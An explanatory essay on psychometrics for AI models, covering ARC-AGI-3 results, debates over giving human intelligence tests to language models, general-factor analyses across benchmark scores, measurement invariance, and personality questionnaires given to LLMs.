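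In 2023 Yang and Kunda wrote that no AI system matched people at visual abstract reasoning, especially when a familiar idea appeared in a new visual form. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that two leading models still scored only 0.43% and 0.18% in 2026. GPT-6 Astra then scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test software. The higher figure comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

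Under the standard conditions, Astra's score depended heavily on how much reasoning the testers allowed. At the low reasoning setting, it scored 17.5%. It scored 98.0% at the same setting with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

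In human testing, norms apply only under the conditions in which the norm group took the test. The people who played these games could remember their thinking from a few moves earlier, so preserving Astra's reasoning seems the fairer comparison with them. ARC Prize keeps the standard conditions because they are the same for every company's models, and because it believes a future AGI should be able to succeed under them. So the 62.7% score is better for comparing models, and the 99.9% score is better for comparing Astra with people. Both are probably above the human average, since OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

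The result is strong evidence against the view that current models only repeat what they have memorised. The test used games that were not public, and when Astra kept its reasoning, it needed about half as many actions per level as the typical person who completed that level. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more actions than people even after they could win.

But the count of actions starts when the game does, so it leaves out any practice during training. Anyone can play the public games, which have the same format, and a person who had spent months on them would also need fewer actions on new games. We can't tell from the score how much practice of this kind contributed to Astra's success.

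When ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. Astra has shown that it can learn one kind of game very efficiently. To validate ARC-AGI-3 the way psychologists validate a test, researchers would need evidence that models with higher scores also learn faster on other tasks, such as learning to use a company's unfamiliar software.

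### Should researchers stop giving AI human tests?

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI should be given tests designed specifically for it instead of human tests. They compare a language model's score on an intelligence test to the reading from a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot is dead.

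They give two reasons why a human test may not be valid for an AI. First, psychologists calibrated the test on a particular population, and the relation between the answers and the attribute being measured may be different outside that population. Nobody would use the SAT, an American college admissions test for older teenagers, to assess young children. Second, AI systems may not have the attribute at all.

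A personality questionnaire can make a model look like an average person even when its answers have nothing to do with the questions. People rate how far they agree with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5, and psychologists reverse the scores for statements that describe the opposite trait. A model that answers 5 to everything gets a 5 for being outgoing and, after the reversal, a 1 for being quiet, which average to 3. That falls within the range of human averages in one reference sample, which ran from 2.89 to 3.66 across five traits.

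Sühr and colleagues also gave GPT-4 the same 60-item questionnaire 100 times. In a sample of 470 people, a statement about being inventive loaded at 0.60 on open-mindedness, meaning the trait accounted for 36% of the variance in their answers. In GPT-4's answers the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6%. The researchers conclude that the statement can't be used to measure GPT-4's personality.

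This experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because it compares differences between people with differences between repeated runs of one model. The Berlin study of daily testing found that one person's day-to-day scores don't follow the structure found across people either, and nobody concludes that the tests are invalid for people. Sühr and colleagues admit that treating one model as a population is open to dispute. A formal check of whether the test works the same way for people and AI would be more convincing with many different models.

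Ability tests also differ from questionnaires because they record whether a model solves a problem, such as an unfamiliar equation, rather than how it describes itself. A model may call itself inventive without being so. The comparison with a heart rate monitor assumes that intelligence is like a pulse, which a robot can't have. But intelligence might be like temperature, which a thermometer can measure in a robot as well as in a person. The dispute is about which of these intelligence resembles, so the analogy can't settle it.

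Sühr and colleagues' arguments support a narrower rule, that nobody should interpret a model's score as a measure of a human trait until someone has validated the test for models. They accept that benchmarks are useful for ranking models and that comparisons with people can be informative. Their concern about the public is also fair. They link reports of models passing the bar exam to misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases that an AI system had invented. They don't show that the exam results misled these lawyers, but anyone who thinks a pass means the same for a model as for a law graduate could easily make the same mistake.

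New tests made for AI would need validation too. MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark designed for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Improving by ten percentage points in law therefore adds almost six times as many correct answers as the same improvement in chemistry. Sühr and colleagues point out that nothing justifies treating law as a better sign of general intelligence than chemistry.

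Yang and Kunda suggest copying the purpose of human tests rather than their individual questions. Alfred Binet developed his tests in France to identify children who would have trouble learning at school, by comparing them with others their age. The equivalent for AI would measure how well different systems learn a range of new tasks, and each whole task would correspond to a single question in a human test. ARC-AGI-3 already does something like this on a small scale, since each of its games is a short learning task.

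Unlike psychologists, AI researchers can also control what the test-taker learns. They could train two copies of a model in the same way, except that one also practises on problems like those in the test. If the copy that practised scores higher on the test but does no better on other reasoning tasks, the practice has improved its achievement and not its intelligence.

People making practical decisions can often do without the test. Employers test applicants because they can't try them all on the job, and they accept a correlation as low as 0.22 because it is better than nothing. But a law firm considering an AI model can give it a thousand old contracts and have its lawyers check a sample of the results.

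## Do AI models have a general factor of their own?

AI models form their own population, separate from the people psychologists have studied. Developers have released thousands of language models, many of which have scores on the same benchmarks. If models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, a high score is evidence about a model's other abilities, even without assuming that the correlations found in people apply to models.

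Researchers have found such correlations, and they are stronger than the ones in people. Their cause is less clear, but it matters because it determines which untested tasks a high score can predict performance on.

### Treating models as test takers

Researchers look for a general factor in AI models the same way psychologists do in people, treating each model as a test taker and each benchmark as a test. They calculate how benchmark scores correlate across models, then run a factor analysis.

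In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of benchmark results. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. They settled on three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in ordinary text), and which together accounted for 82% of the variance. They concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic".

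However, their three factors correlated with one another, as Thurstone's did. The correlations were 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 between comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 between reasoning and language modelling. By the same arithmetic as in the four-test example, a general factor above them would have loadings of about 1.00 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.43 for language modelling. These figures are very rough because they come from only 29 models, but they don't count against a general factor.

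The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had reasoning scores of 3.58 and 3.11. The next best model scored 1.04, and 23 of the 29 models scored below zero. The two InstructGPT versions account for about 78% of the variance in the reasoning scores. A second analysis, using a method better suited to small samples, produced much the same three factors, but it used the same 29 models.

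David Ilić and Gilles Gignac studied far more models in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. In March 2024 they downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and removed near-copies, which left 591. All the correlations between the 12 tests were positive, with an average of 0.73. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, and its omega hierarchical was 0.94, higher than usual for human test batteries.

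The researchers had originally planned a different model. They sorted the tests into four of the broad abilities in the CHC model (fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge) and expected a general factor above them. That model gave negative variances for two of the four abilities, which is impossible. Models with one or two factors fitted poorly. The researchers then built a model with a general factor, a narrower factor for reading and knowledge, and extra links between three pairs of similar tests. They added one of those links because the software suggested it. This model fitted acceptably, but models usually do after researchers adjust them to their data. The strong positive correlations don't depend on any of these choices. The evidence that AI abilities form a hierarchy like the human one is much weaker, because the test of that idea failed.

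Two later studies found an even larger general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, including tests of science, programming and competition mathematics. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and the benchmarks' loadings on it ranged from 0.77 to 0.94. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. His main analysis used the 19 models that had scores on all five of the best-covered benchmarks, and the first component accounted for 90% of the variance.

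*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) has the largest sample, with 4,395 models and 19 kinds of problem from one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

| | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 0.56 | 33% (first of three factors) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 65.6% |
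| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | about 0.75, from the loadings | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | about 0.87, from the component | 90% (principal component) |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 (rank correlation) | 72% of the variance the tests share |

The percentages in the last column come from different methods, so the average correlations are easier to compare. All of these correlations are above the human average of 0.45 to 0.50.

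### Is the factor really stronger than in people?

Part of the difference comes from the tests. The reliability of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that isn't random error, and random error lowers correlations. People get tired and bored, so their tests have to be short, which makes them less reliable. A benchmark can have thousands of questions, and the median reliability of the tests in Ilić and Gignac's study was 0.97. For human tests, they give 0.88 as the published average for one of the Wechsler batteries and suggest that reliability in practice is closer to 0.75 to 0.80.

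Their tests also used only words or numbers, whereas human batteries usually include spatial problems. The fairest human comparison is therefore with the verbal tests in the Wechsler batteries, which correlate with each other at 0.55 to 0.60. Dividing an average correlation by the average reliability estimates what the correlation would be without random error. For the language models this gives 0.73 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.75. For the human verbal tests it gives about 0.65 with the published reliability and 0.74 with the lower one. Tests of this kind may therefore correlate almost as strongly in humans as in language models.

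The strength of a general factor also depends on who takes the tests. If a psychologist tested children aged 5 to 15 together, almost any two tests would correlate strongly, because the older children would do better on both. Samples of AI models are often mixed in a similar way. The largest model in Burnell and colleagues' sample had about 1,300 times as many parameters as the smallest. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) A researcher who tested only the leading models from a single month would probably find a weaker factor.

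### Size and release date

Model size is the most obvious reason for scores to rise together. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of parameters and the general factor. The gains were steep up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradual after that. If size affects the tests only through the general factor, it contributes about 0.54² × 0.656, or 0.19, to the average correlation of 0.73.

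Kearns measured this more directly, by predicting each score from the model's parameter count and then correlating the prediction errors. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In both data sets, parameter counts explain roughly a quarter of the average correlation.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, a stand-in for model size. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tests share. In a new statistical model of the same scores, which includes size as an influence on every ability, two factors accounted for 41% and 36%, and a third for 14%.

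But the new model, unlike the old one, also stretches the scale of the scores near the bottom, where AI models are guessing, and near the top, where they can't improve much further. Kearns fitted a version that stretched the scale but left size out, and its three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%, so there was no dominant factor even without size. The factors in these statistical models can also correlate, so finding two large ones doesn't rule out a general factor above them. The fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size, though most of the correlation remains unexplained.

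Parameter count is only part of a model's scale, however. Scale also includes the amount of text the model trains on, and Ilić and Gignac note that adding parameters without more text brings smaller gains. They didn't have figures on training text for enough models to study this. If they had, scale as a whole would probably have explained more.

Release date has a similar effect, because developers have improved nearly everything about their models over time. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated skills, but release date explains 60% of the variance in each. Scores on the two will still correlate at √0.60 × √0.60 = 0.60, since newer models do better on both.

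In Krakauer's data, release date explained 47% of the variance on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and 72% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. By the same calculation, date alone would make these two benchmarks correlate at 0.58. To remove the trend, he fitted a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. This is like comparing children only with others of the same age. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%.

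A substantial factor therefore remains after correcting for release date, but the correction is incomplete. Companies often release large and small versions of a model together, as Anthropic did with Claude 3, and removing the effect of date doesn't remove the difference in size. A straight line also fits badly when scores climb quickly and then level off near 100%, so part of the shared trend remains. No study here removes the effects of size, date and amount of training text at once.

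### Training data, copies and preparation

Language models' scores on different tests can correlate because the models train on similar mixtures of text in different amounts. A model that trains on ten times as much text gets about ten times as much law, chemistry and programming, and is likely to improve at all three. If developers all used the same amount but chose different mixtures, more programming would mean less of something else, and some of the correlations might be negative. Researchers often mention shared training data as a cause, since most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. But if every model had trained on exactly the same text, the text couldn't explain why some models do better than others, just as a capacity that everyone has equally adds nothing to g.

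Many models are also modified copies of others. In Burnell and colleagues' sample, 17 of the 29 models came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Copies can inflate the correlations between benchmarks. For example, if a website has two original models and three benchmarks that test unrelated skills, there is a one in four chance that the same model is better on all three. If it is, and developers upload a hundred slightly altered copies of each model, the benchmarks will correlate almost perfectly across the 200 copies, but only because of the difference between the two originals.

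Copies make a chance pattern look certain, though they don't favour positive correlations in particular. Ilić and Gignac's results barely changed between samples of 2,415, 1,599 and 591 models. For the smallest sample, they treated two models as duplicates if they had the same number of parameters and similar names. But two developers can modify the same original and give their versions quite different names, so the number of independent cases is probably well below 591.

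As Krakauer points out, companies also prepare their models for the benchmarks they know people will use, which has no real equivalent in intelligence testing. A company with plenty of money can prepare a model for every popular benchmark. The model's scores will then rise together, even if the preparation for each benchmark helps with nothing else. This would be the most misleading cause of a general factor, because the factor would predict only scores on popular benchmarks. None of these studies measured how much preparation each model had.

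### How narrow are the tests?

Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study came from MMLU, and three of those used questions from the same set of elementary mathematics problems. The three tests of specialised knowledge correlated with one another at 0.98 to 0.99, so they were practically one test. None of the 12 measured spatial ability, short-term memory or speed. For this reason the researchers called their factor "artificial general ability" rather than "artificial general intelligence".

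The choice of tests probably explains why Burnell and colleagues found three factors when others found one. Four of their tasks measured language modelling, or how well a model predicts ordinary text, which the later studies didn't test. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to harm this ability. At each of the three smaller sizes of OpenAI model in the sample, the tuned version had a much lower language modelling score than the untuned one. Across the sample, tuning correlated at −0.50 with language modelling and 0.44 with reasoning. So AI abilities don't have to rise together, and a battery that tests both language modelling and reasoning will show this.

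Krakauer's results also depend on which benchmarks are included. When he added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 62%. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, had almost no correlation with MMLU-Pro (0.04). But only nine models had scores on all six benchmarks, so the change in models may have contributed to the fall as much as the added benchmark did.

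Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 a set of matrix puzzles drawn as pictures. The best model scored about 49%, while people average 81%. The models' puzzle scores correlated at only 0.09 with their average scores on 11 standard benchmarks. This is surprising because matrix tests are among the best measures of g in people, but it is only weak evidence, since with ten models the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.57 to 0.68. The puzzle scores correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI-2, which also uses visual patterns, although only six models had scores on both.

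### Has the factor become weaker?

Krakauer's title, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, refers to a change over time. He divided the models into four periods and analyzed each separately, using the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH (competition mathematics problems).

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
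| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

He suggests that the factor was strongest while every company was building larger models of the same kind, and weakened as companies began to specialise. He associates its last decline with models like OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, which was one of the first to work through long chains of reasoning before answering.

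The last figure, 64%, comes from only four models. Even if four benchmarks had nothing in common, the first component of four models' scores on them would capture a little over 60% of the variance on average. So we can't tell from the 64% whether the factor weakened, or whether these models had one at all. Krakauer acknowledges that a second factor can't be confirmed with so few models.

He puts more weight on the earlier fall, from 92% to 77% when he included GPQA Diamond. Those figures correspond to average correlations of about 0.90 and 0.71, with seven models in each period. But a single correlation of 0.90 across seven models has a 95% interval from about 0.46 to 0.99, so a drop to 0.71 could easily be due to chance.

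Even a real fall might not mean that models were specialising. The average score rose from 59% to 80% between those two periods. As models approach full marks, the differences between their scores shrink, and chance accounts for more of the differences that remain. This lowers the correlations even if the models' abilities are as closely linked as before. Haznitrama and colleagues used newer and harder benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and the 2025 edition of a mathematics competition, and one factor still accounted for 75% of the variance. Their sample probably includes many models from after September 2024, which makes a collapse at that point less likely.

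Krakauer also describes a "great rotation", in which adding the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 shifted the benchmarks' weights in the first component by 6.4 degrees. The old and new weights therefore have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so the component was almost the same as before.

### Do the models make hidden trade-offs?

Krakauer also found evidence for specialisation when he removed the first component and correlated what remained. Seven of the ten correlations between his five benchmarks were then negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that, once the general factor is removed, abilities trade off against each other, as knowledge does against programming.

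But removing the first component makes correlations negative whether or not there is any trade-off. Suppose a model has standardised scores z₁ to z₅ on five benchmarks that all have the same weight in the first component. The component is then just the model's average score, z̄, on a different scale, and removing it leaves

eᵢ = zᵢ − z̄

For example, a model with scores of 1.2, 0.9, 1.0, 0.8 and 1.1 has an average of 1.0, and subtracting that average leaves remainders of 0.2, −0.1, 0, −0.2 and 0.1. The remainders add up to zero for every model, so a model that scores above its own average on one benchmark must score below it on at least one other.

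Since the sum of the five remainders is always zero, the variance of the sum is zero too. That variance is made up of the five variances and the covariances of the pairs. There are ten pairs and each counts twice, so if every remainder has variance v and the average covariance is c,

5v + 20c = 0

which gives c/v = −1/4. The average correlation must be −0.25. With k benchmarks it is −1/(k − 1).

The weights in Krakauer's first component range only from 0.44 to 0.46, so the assumption of equal weights is nearly true, and his average of −0.24 is almost exactly what that assumption implies. He would have found about the same average if all five benchmarks measured one ability plus random error, with no specialisation, so the negative average isn't evidence of hidden trade-offs.

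He also reports that four of the six correlations between his four core benchmarks were negative in both the second and third periods, and treats this as a sign of something real in the models. But with four benchmarks, the average correlation is forced to be −0.33, so most pairs should be negative in any period.

Individual correlations can still be informative if they are far from −0.25. MATH and GPQA Diamond had a remaining correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53. With 19 models, correlations this high are unlikely to occur by chance. Krakauer calls the first pair reasoning and the second execution. That may be right, but MATH and GPQA Diamond are also harder, and models reached high scores on them later, so the grouping may only reflect difficulty. All of these correlations concern only the 10% of the variance that the first component does not explain.

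### Is it the same factor as in people?

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) presents a "theorem" that the general factor in language models is a function of correlations in the training data, constraints of the architecture, sensitivity to the wording of prompts, and the way models split text into pieces. According to the theorem, this factor "shares no common factors with human g".

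Reddy doesn't derive this conclusion, specify the function, show that the list is complete or run a factor analysis. A study of nine models would be a poor basis for a factor analysis. The conclusion would also require a complete list of the causes of human g, which psychologists don't have. Some overlap in causes is still possible. Children who go to good schools learn more mathematics and more history, which is similar to a model training on more of both.

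The study's main finding looks more like a marking error than a fact about AI models. On the knowledge questions, every model scored 100% when answers had to match the expected answer exactly, but only 25% to 62% when another AI model judged the answers. Exact matching should be the stricter method, since in the study's example a correct but wordy answer about the capital of France fails the exact match and passes with the judge.

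It is more useful to compare the known causes with the theories of human g. A model's size is a little like brain size in people, since both are physical quantities that correlate with better performance on many tests but aren't abilities themselves. The amount of training text fits Thomson's theory better. Text teaches a model many separate facts and skills, and a model trained on more text will probably have more of the ones a particular test requires. Mutualism would require skills to improve one another during training, for instance if learning to program made a model better at logic. The scores of finished models can't show whether that happens.

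Krakauer suggests that the factor would reflect a real mechanism if it came from the architecture the models share. Almost all of these models use the same basic design, the transformer, which may well be why a single model can do so many things. But a design they share can't explain why some models do better than others.

AI researchers control how they build a model, so they can also test a suspected cause directly. Google trained four versions of its PaLM 2 model, ranging from 3.86 to 16.1 billion parameters, and tested them on 27 benchmarks. Ilić and Gignac note that performance improved with size, though not equally on every benchmark. This is better evidence that size is a common cause than any correlation across models from different companies.

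### Predicting scores on other tasks

People who only want to predict a model's performance on another task can partly ignore these causes. Kearns tested such predictions by hiding each of the 19 kinds of problem in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. These estimates predicted the best fifth of the hidden scores more accurately than parameter counts did in all 19 cases, and their average squared error was about a third as large. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose work Kearns describes, had similar success with 77 models. They summarised seven benchmarks in three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variance, and used the components to predict performance on more complex tasks.

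So data on AI models do support predicting a model's performance on one test from its performance on another, within limits. At a correlation of 0.73, we can expect a model that outscores 98 in 100 others on one benchmark to outscore about 93 in 100 on another. This predicts the model's rank among other models, not how it compares with people, and it applies only to tasks and models like those in the sample. If a new model leads on nine of Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks, we have good reason to expect a high score on the tenth, but much less reason to expect one on matrix puzzles drawn as pictures.

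## How can we test whether a score measures the same thing in people and AI?

Scores on different tests correlate across people and, separately, across AI models. These correlations aren't enough to put a person and a model on the same scale, because the test also has to work the same way in both groups. Psychologists developed a formal method for checking this when they compare groups of people, such as those who take a questionnaire in different languages.

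They call the condition measurement invariance. Test takers with the same level of the attribute must have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. The psychologist William Meredith gave the standard definition in 1993:

F(X | ξ, group) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score, ξ is the test taker's true level of the attribute, and F is the distribution of scores at that level. Once we know that level, learning whether the test taker is a person or an AI model should not change our prediction of the score.

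Groups can meet this condition and still have different average scores. Men weigh more than women on average, but a bathroom scale works equally well for both if a man and a woman who each weigh 70 kg get the same reading. If AI models are better at reasoning than people, they will score higher on an invariant test of reasoning.

### Four levels

To check the condition, researchers add one term to the factor model:

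x = τ + λξ + e

As before, λ is the test's loading and e is the remainder. The new term τ, the intercept, is the average score of test takers whose ability is zero. The earlier examples omitted it because they covered one group, whose average score was zero by definition. With two groups, researchers use a common scale, such as one on which the average person's ability and score are both 0.

They then check four levels of invariance in order, because each level requires the ones before it.

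| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which tests load on which factors | Whether the same kinds of ability organise the scores |
| Metric | The loadings, λ | Differences in ability within each group |
| Scalar | The intercepts, τ | The groups' average abilities |
| Strict | The variance of the remainders, e | Individual scores, using the same norms |

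If vocabulary and matrices reflect two abilities in people but only one in AI models, configural invariance fails and there is no common ability to compare. If both the factors and the loadings match, one more unit of ability adds the same number of points in either group, so a score gap between two models represents the same difference in ability as an equal gap between two people. Judging whether a model is more able than a person also requires equal intercepts.

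The variance of the remainders matters for decisions about individuals. Suppose people and models with an ability of 1 both average 0.8 on a test, but the remainder has a standard deviation of 0.6 in people and 0.2 in models. An employer who requires a score of 1.4 would accept about 16% of these people and about 0.1% of these models, although they are equally able. When the remainders follow a bell curve, passing all four levels is the same as meeting Meredith's condition.

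### When the answers have leaked

Suppose a matrix test has τ = 0 and λ = 0.8 in people. In AI models λ is also 0.8, but τ is 1 because some of the answers were in their training data. A model with an ability of 0, the same as the average person's, will score 1.0 on average. Someone who applies the human equation will solve 1.0 = 0.8ξ and conclude that the model's ability is 1.25, higher than about 89% of people. (An estimate that allows for luck, like the one for the pocket calculator, would be 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, which is still far too high.)

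The leak doesn't affect comparisons between models. A model with an ability of 1 scores 1.8, so the gap between the two models is 0.8 points, which correctly implies a one-unit difference in ability. The correlations between tests also stay the same, because adding one point to every model's score doesn't change the differences between models. We therefore can't detect a leak of this kind from a general factor among AI models, however strong that factor is.

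Other tests may reveal it. The next table uses the four tests from the earlier examples and assumes that the models' true ability averages 0.

| | Loading | Models' average if only matrices leaked | Models' average if all four leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrices | 0.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vocabulary | 0.7 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Paper folding | 0.6 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Map reading | 0.5 | 0 | 0.63 |

In the first case, no single level of ability would give people an average of 1.00 on matrices and 0 on everything else, so scalar invariance fails. Researchers still have to decide which tests work differently in the two groups. The models might have an ability of 1.25, and the other three tests might be unusually hard for them. Researchers usually assume that most of the tests work the same way in both groups, and so attribute the failure to the matrices test.

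In the second case, the averages exactly match those of people with an ability of 1.25, so nothing looks wrong. Leaks would match the loadings this precisely only by coincidence, but leaks that came close could go unnoticed in a small sample. Researchers therefore need to know something about the models' training data as well as their scores.

### Checking one question at a time

Researchers can run a similar check on each question in a test. A question shows differential item functioning (DIF) if test takers from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly despite having equal ability. For example, a mathematics problem written in difficult English is harder for pupils still learning English than for classmates who are equally good at mathematics.

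One common method fits this equation to each question:

ln(P/(1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁R + β₂G + β₃RG

P is the chance of a correct answer, and R is the number of other questions the test taker got right, used as a proxy for ability. G is 0 for people and 1 for AI models. If β₂ and β₃ are both zero, equally able people and models have the same chance of answering correctly. If only β₂ differs from zero, one group has the same advantage at every level of ability, much like a different intercept. For example, if β₂ is 1.1 and β₃ is zero, models have a 75% chance of answering correctly when equally able people have a 50% chance. If β₃ differs from zero, the advantage changes with ability, much like a different loading.

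Because R comes from the same test, this method can only find questions that are unusually easy or hard for models compared with the rest of the test. If the training data contained the answers to every question, R would rise too, and the method might miss the problem.

### What a fair comparison requires

A researcher who tests people can define the population as, say, British adults under forty, but it is less obvious which AI systems to include. The population might be every model that developers have shared online or only the best model from each company, and the loadings could differ between the two. The population also changes quickly, because companies release new models every month. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models that stood in for survey respondents, also warns that a company's model may give different answers six months later, even under the same name.

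It is hard to find enough independent models for this comparison. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) ran a factor analysis on more than 4,000 models from one public leaderboard in *AI Cartography*, but many publicly shared models are modified copies of others, so the number of independent cases is much smaller. With 30 independent models, a correlation of 0.5 between two tests has a 95% confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.73, so the true correlation could be far from the human one without the researcher noticing. A small study that finds no difference between people and models therefore does not show that they are the same.

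The test also has to be hard enough for the models' scores to differ, because loadings are calculated from those differences. The leading models now come close to full marks on many tests written for people, so the models that still make enough mistakes to study tend to be older or smaller. Harder questions help only up to a point, because if they are too hard, most people will get almost everything wrong. The method works only where people and models overlap in ability, and that overlap shrinks as models improve.

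Finally, both groups need the same questions under the same conditions, including the language. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared AI models' answers to the same questions in English and in other languages. An average of 48.3% of the questions showed DIF relative to English on a set of school mathematics problems, and 31.8% did on MMLU. On both benchmarks, changing the language typically shifted the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Translation can change how a question works even when all the test takers are AI models, so researchers can't assume that a question works the same way for models and people.

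None of the studies described below meets all these conditions.

### Personality questionnaires

Much of the research on whether human tests work the same way in AI models concerns personality. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) first checks whether answers are consistent. Someone who agrees with "I am extraverted", for example, should disagree with "I am introverted". Test takers rated each statement from 1 to 5. The researchers reversed the ratings of statements that describe the opposite of a trait, so that a 5 became a 1, and subtracted their average from the average for the other statements. The result is 0 for someone whose answers are fully consistent and 4 for someone who gives every statement a 5. It averaged close to zero among more than a million people who had answered the questionnaire online. It was 0.6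 for GPT-4, higher than for 89% of people but within the human range. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 it was about 1.5, which is extremely rare in people.

The researchers then used a questionnaire of 60 statements that measures five personality traits. In people, the statements fall into five groups, each loading mainly on its own factor. A model gives nearly the same answers every time, so its answers vary too little to correlate. To create variation, the researchers asked the model to play different characters, such as someone who loves to hike, or fixed its first answer in advance. They collected 100 completed questionnaires for each setup. None of the three models' answers formed the five groups. Configural invariance had therefore failed, and there was no point comparing loadings or intercepts.

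*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared questionnaire answers from 365 British adults with answers from about 400 runs of each of three GPT models. One questionnaire covered six ordinary traits, and the other covered darker ones, such as sadism. One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some statements on every run, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the questionnaire on darker traits had too little in common to suggest any factor. On the six ordinary traits, the analysis of GPT-3.5 produced correlations between factors above 1, which is impossible, and the analysis of the other version of GPT-4 never reached a solution.

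Peereboom and colleagues couldn't run a formal invariance test, because it requires the expected factors to appear in each group first. The human answers didn't fit the expected six-factor model very well either. But when the researchers let the data determine the factors, most of the statements that belong together grouped together in people.

Both studies treat repeated runs of one model as if they were different people, so they have the same weakness as the later experiment with 100 runs of GPT-4. Studies that compare many different models avoid this problem.

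Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models tests of personality and attitudes to risk. According to *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, the 56-model study found that response bias accounted for 81 to 90% of the variance in the models' answers but only 9 to 16% in people's. Response bias is a tendency to favour certain answers whatever the question, such as always agreeing. *Personality Without Persons?* (2026) looked for the five familiar personality factors and found that four of them were almost indistinguishable, with correlations of at least 0.92. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores.

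In the broadest of these studies, *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects including personality, empathy, values and well-being, and reduced each questionnaire to one score. The first principal component of these scores captured 47.1% of the variance, compared with 12.0% for the second. If the questionnaires had nothing in common, the first component would capture about 8% in a sample of this size. Some 32 of the 45 questionnaires correlated with the first component at more than 0.5, ignoring the sign.

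The researchers call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. To check this interpretation, they had three psychology interns rate 300 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Models that scored high on the component tended to agree more with statements about an inner life and less with statements that make a person look good. A model that won't claim any feelings may therefore get unusual scores for empathy, mindfulness and control of emotions, though these scores reflect how it describes itself rather than three separate traits.

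This interpretation is incomplete, because the interns' ratings explained only 22.1% of the variation in how statements correlated with the component. People did not answer the same 45 questionnaires, so we don't know how large a component the same analysis would find in human answers. The researchers also summarised each questionnaire using the pattern that best separated the models, which probably made a shared component easier to find. The result is good evidence that something broad affects models' answers across questionnaires, but it does not directly test invariance.

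There are two reasons not to dismiss all such questionnaires. First, the format may be part of the problem. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) describes a study that judged models' values from text the models wrote freely instead of from ratings, and largely recovered the arrangement of values found in people. Second, questionnaires often fail invariance tests across human groups too. *GYROval* cites a widely used index of values that isn't invariant across countries. The index's creator thinks strict invariance is too demanding a requirement, while other researchers reply that ignoring failures distorts the conclusions.

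But that dispute is mostly about the higher levels. If two countries have the same factors but different intercepts, researchers can often correct for the difference or restrict their comparisons. In the studies by Sühr and by Peereboom, the models' answers didn't even have the same factors as people's.

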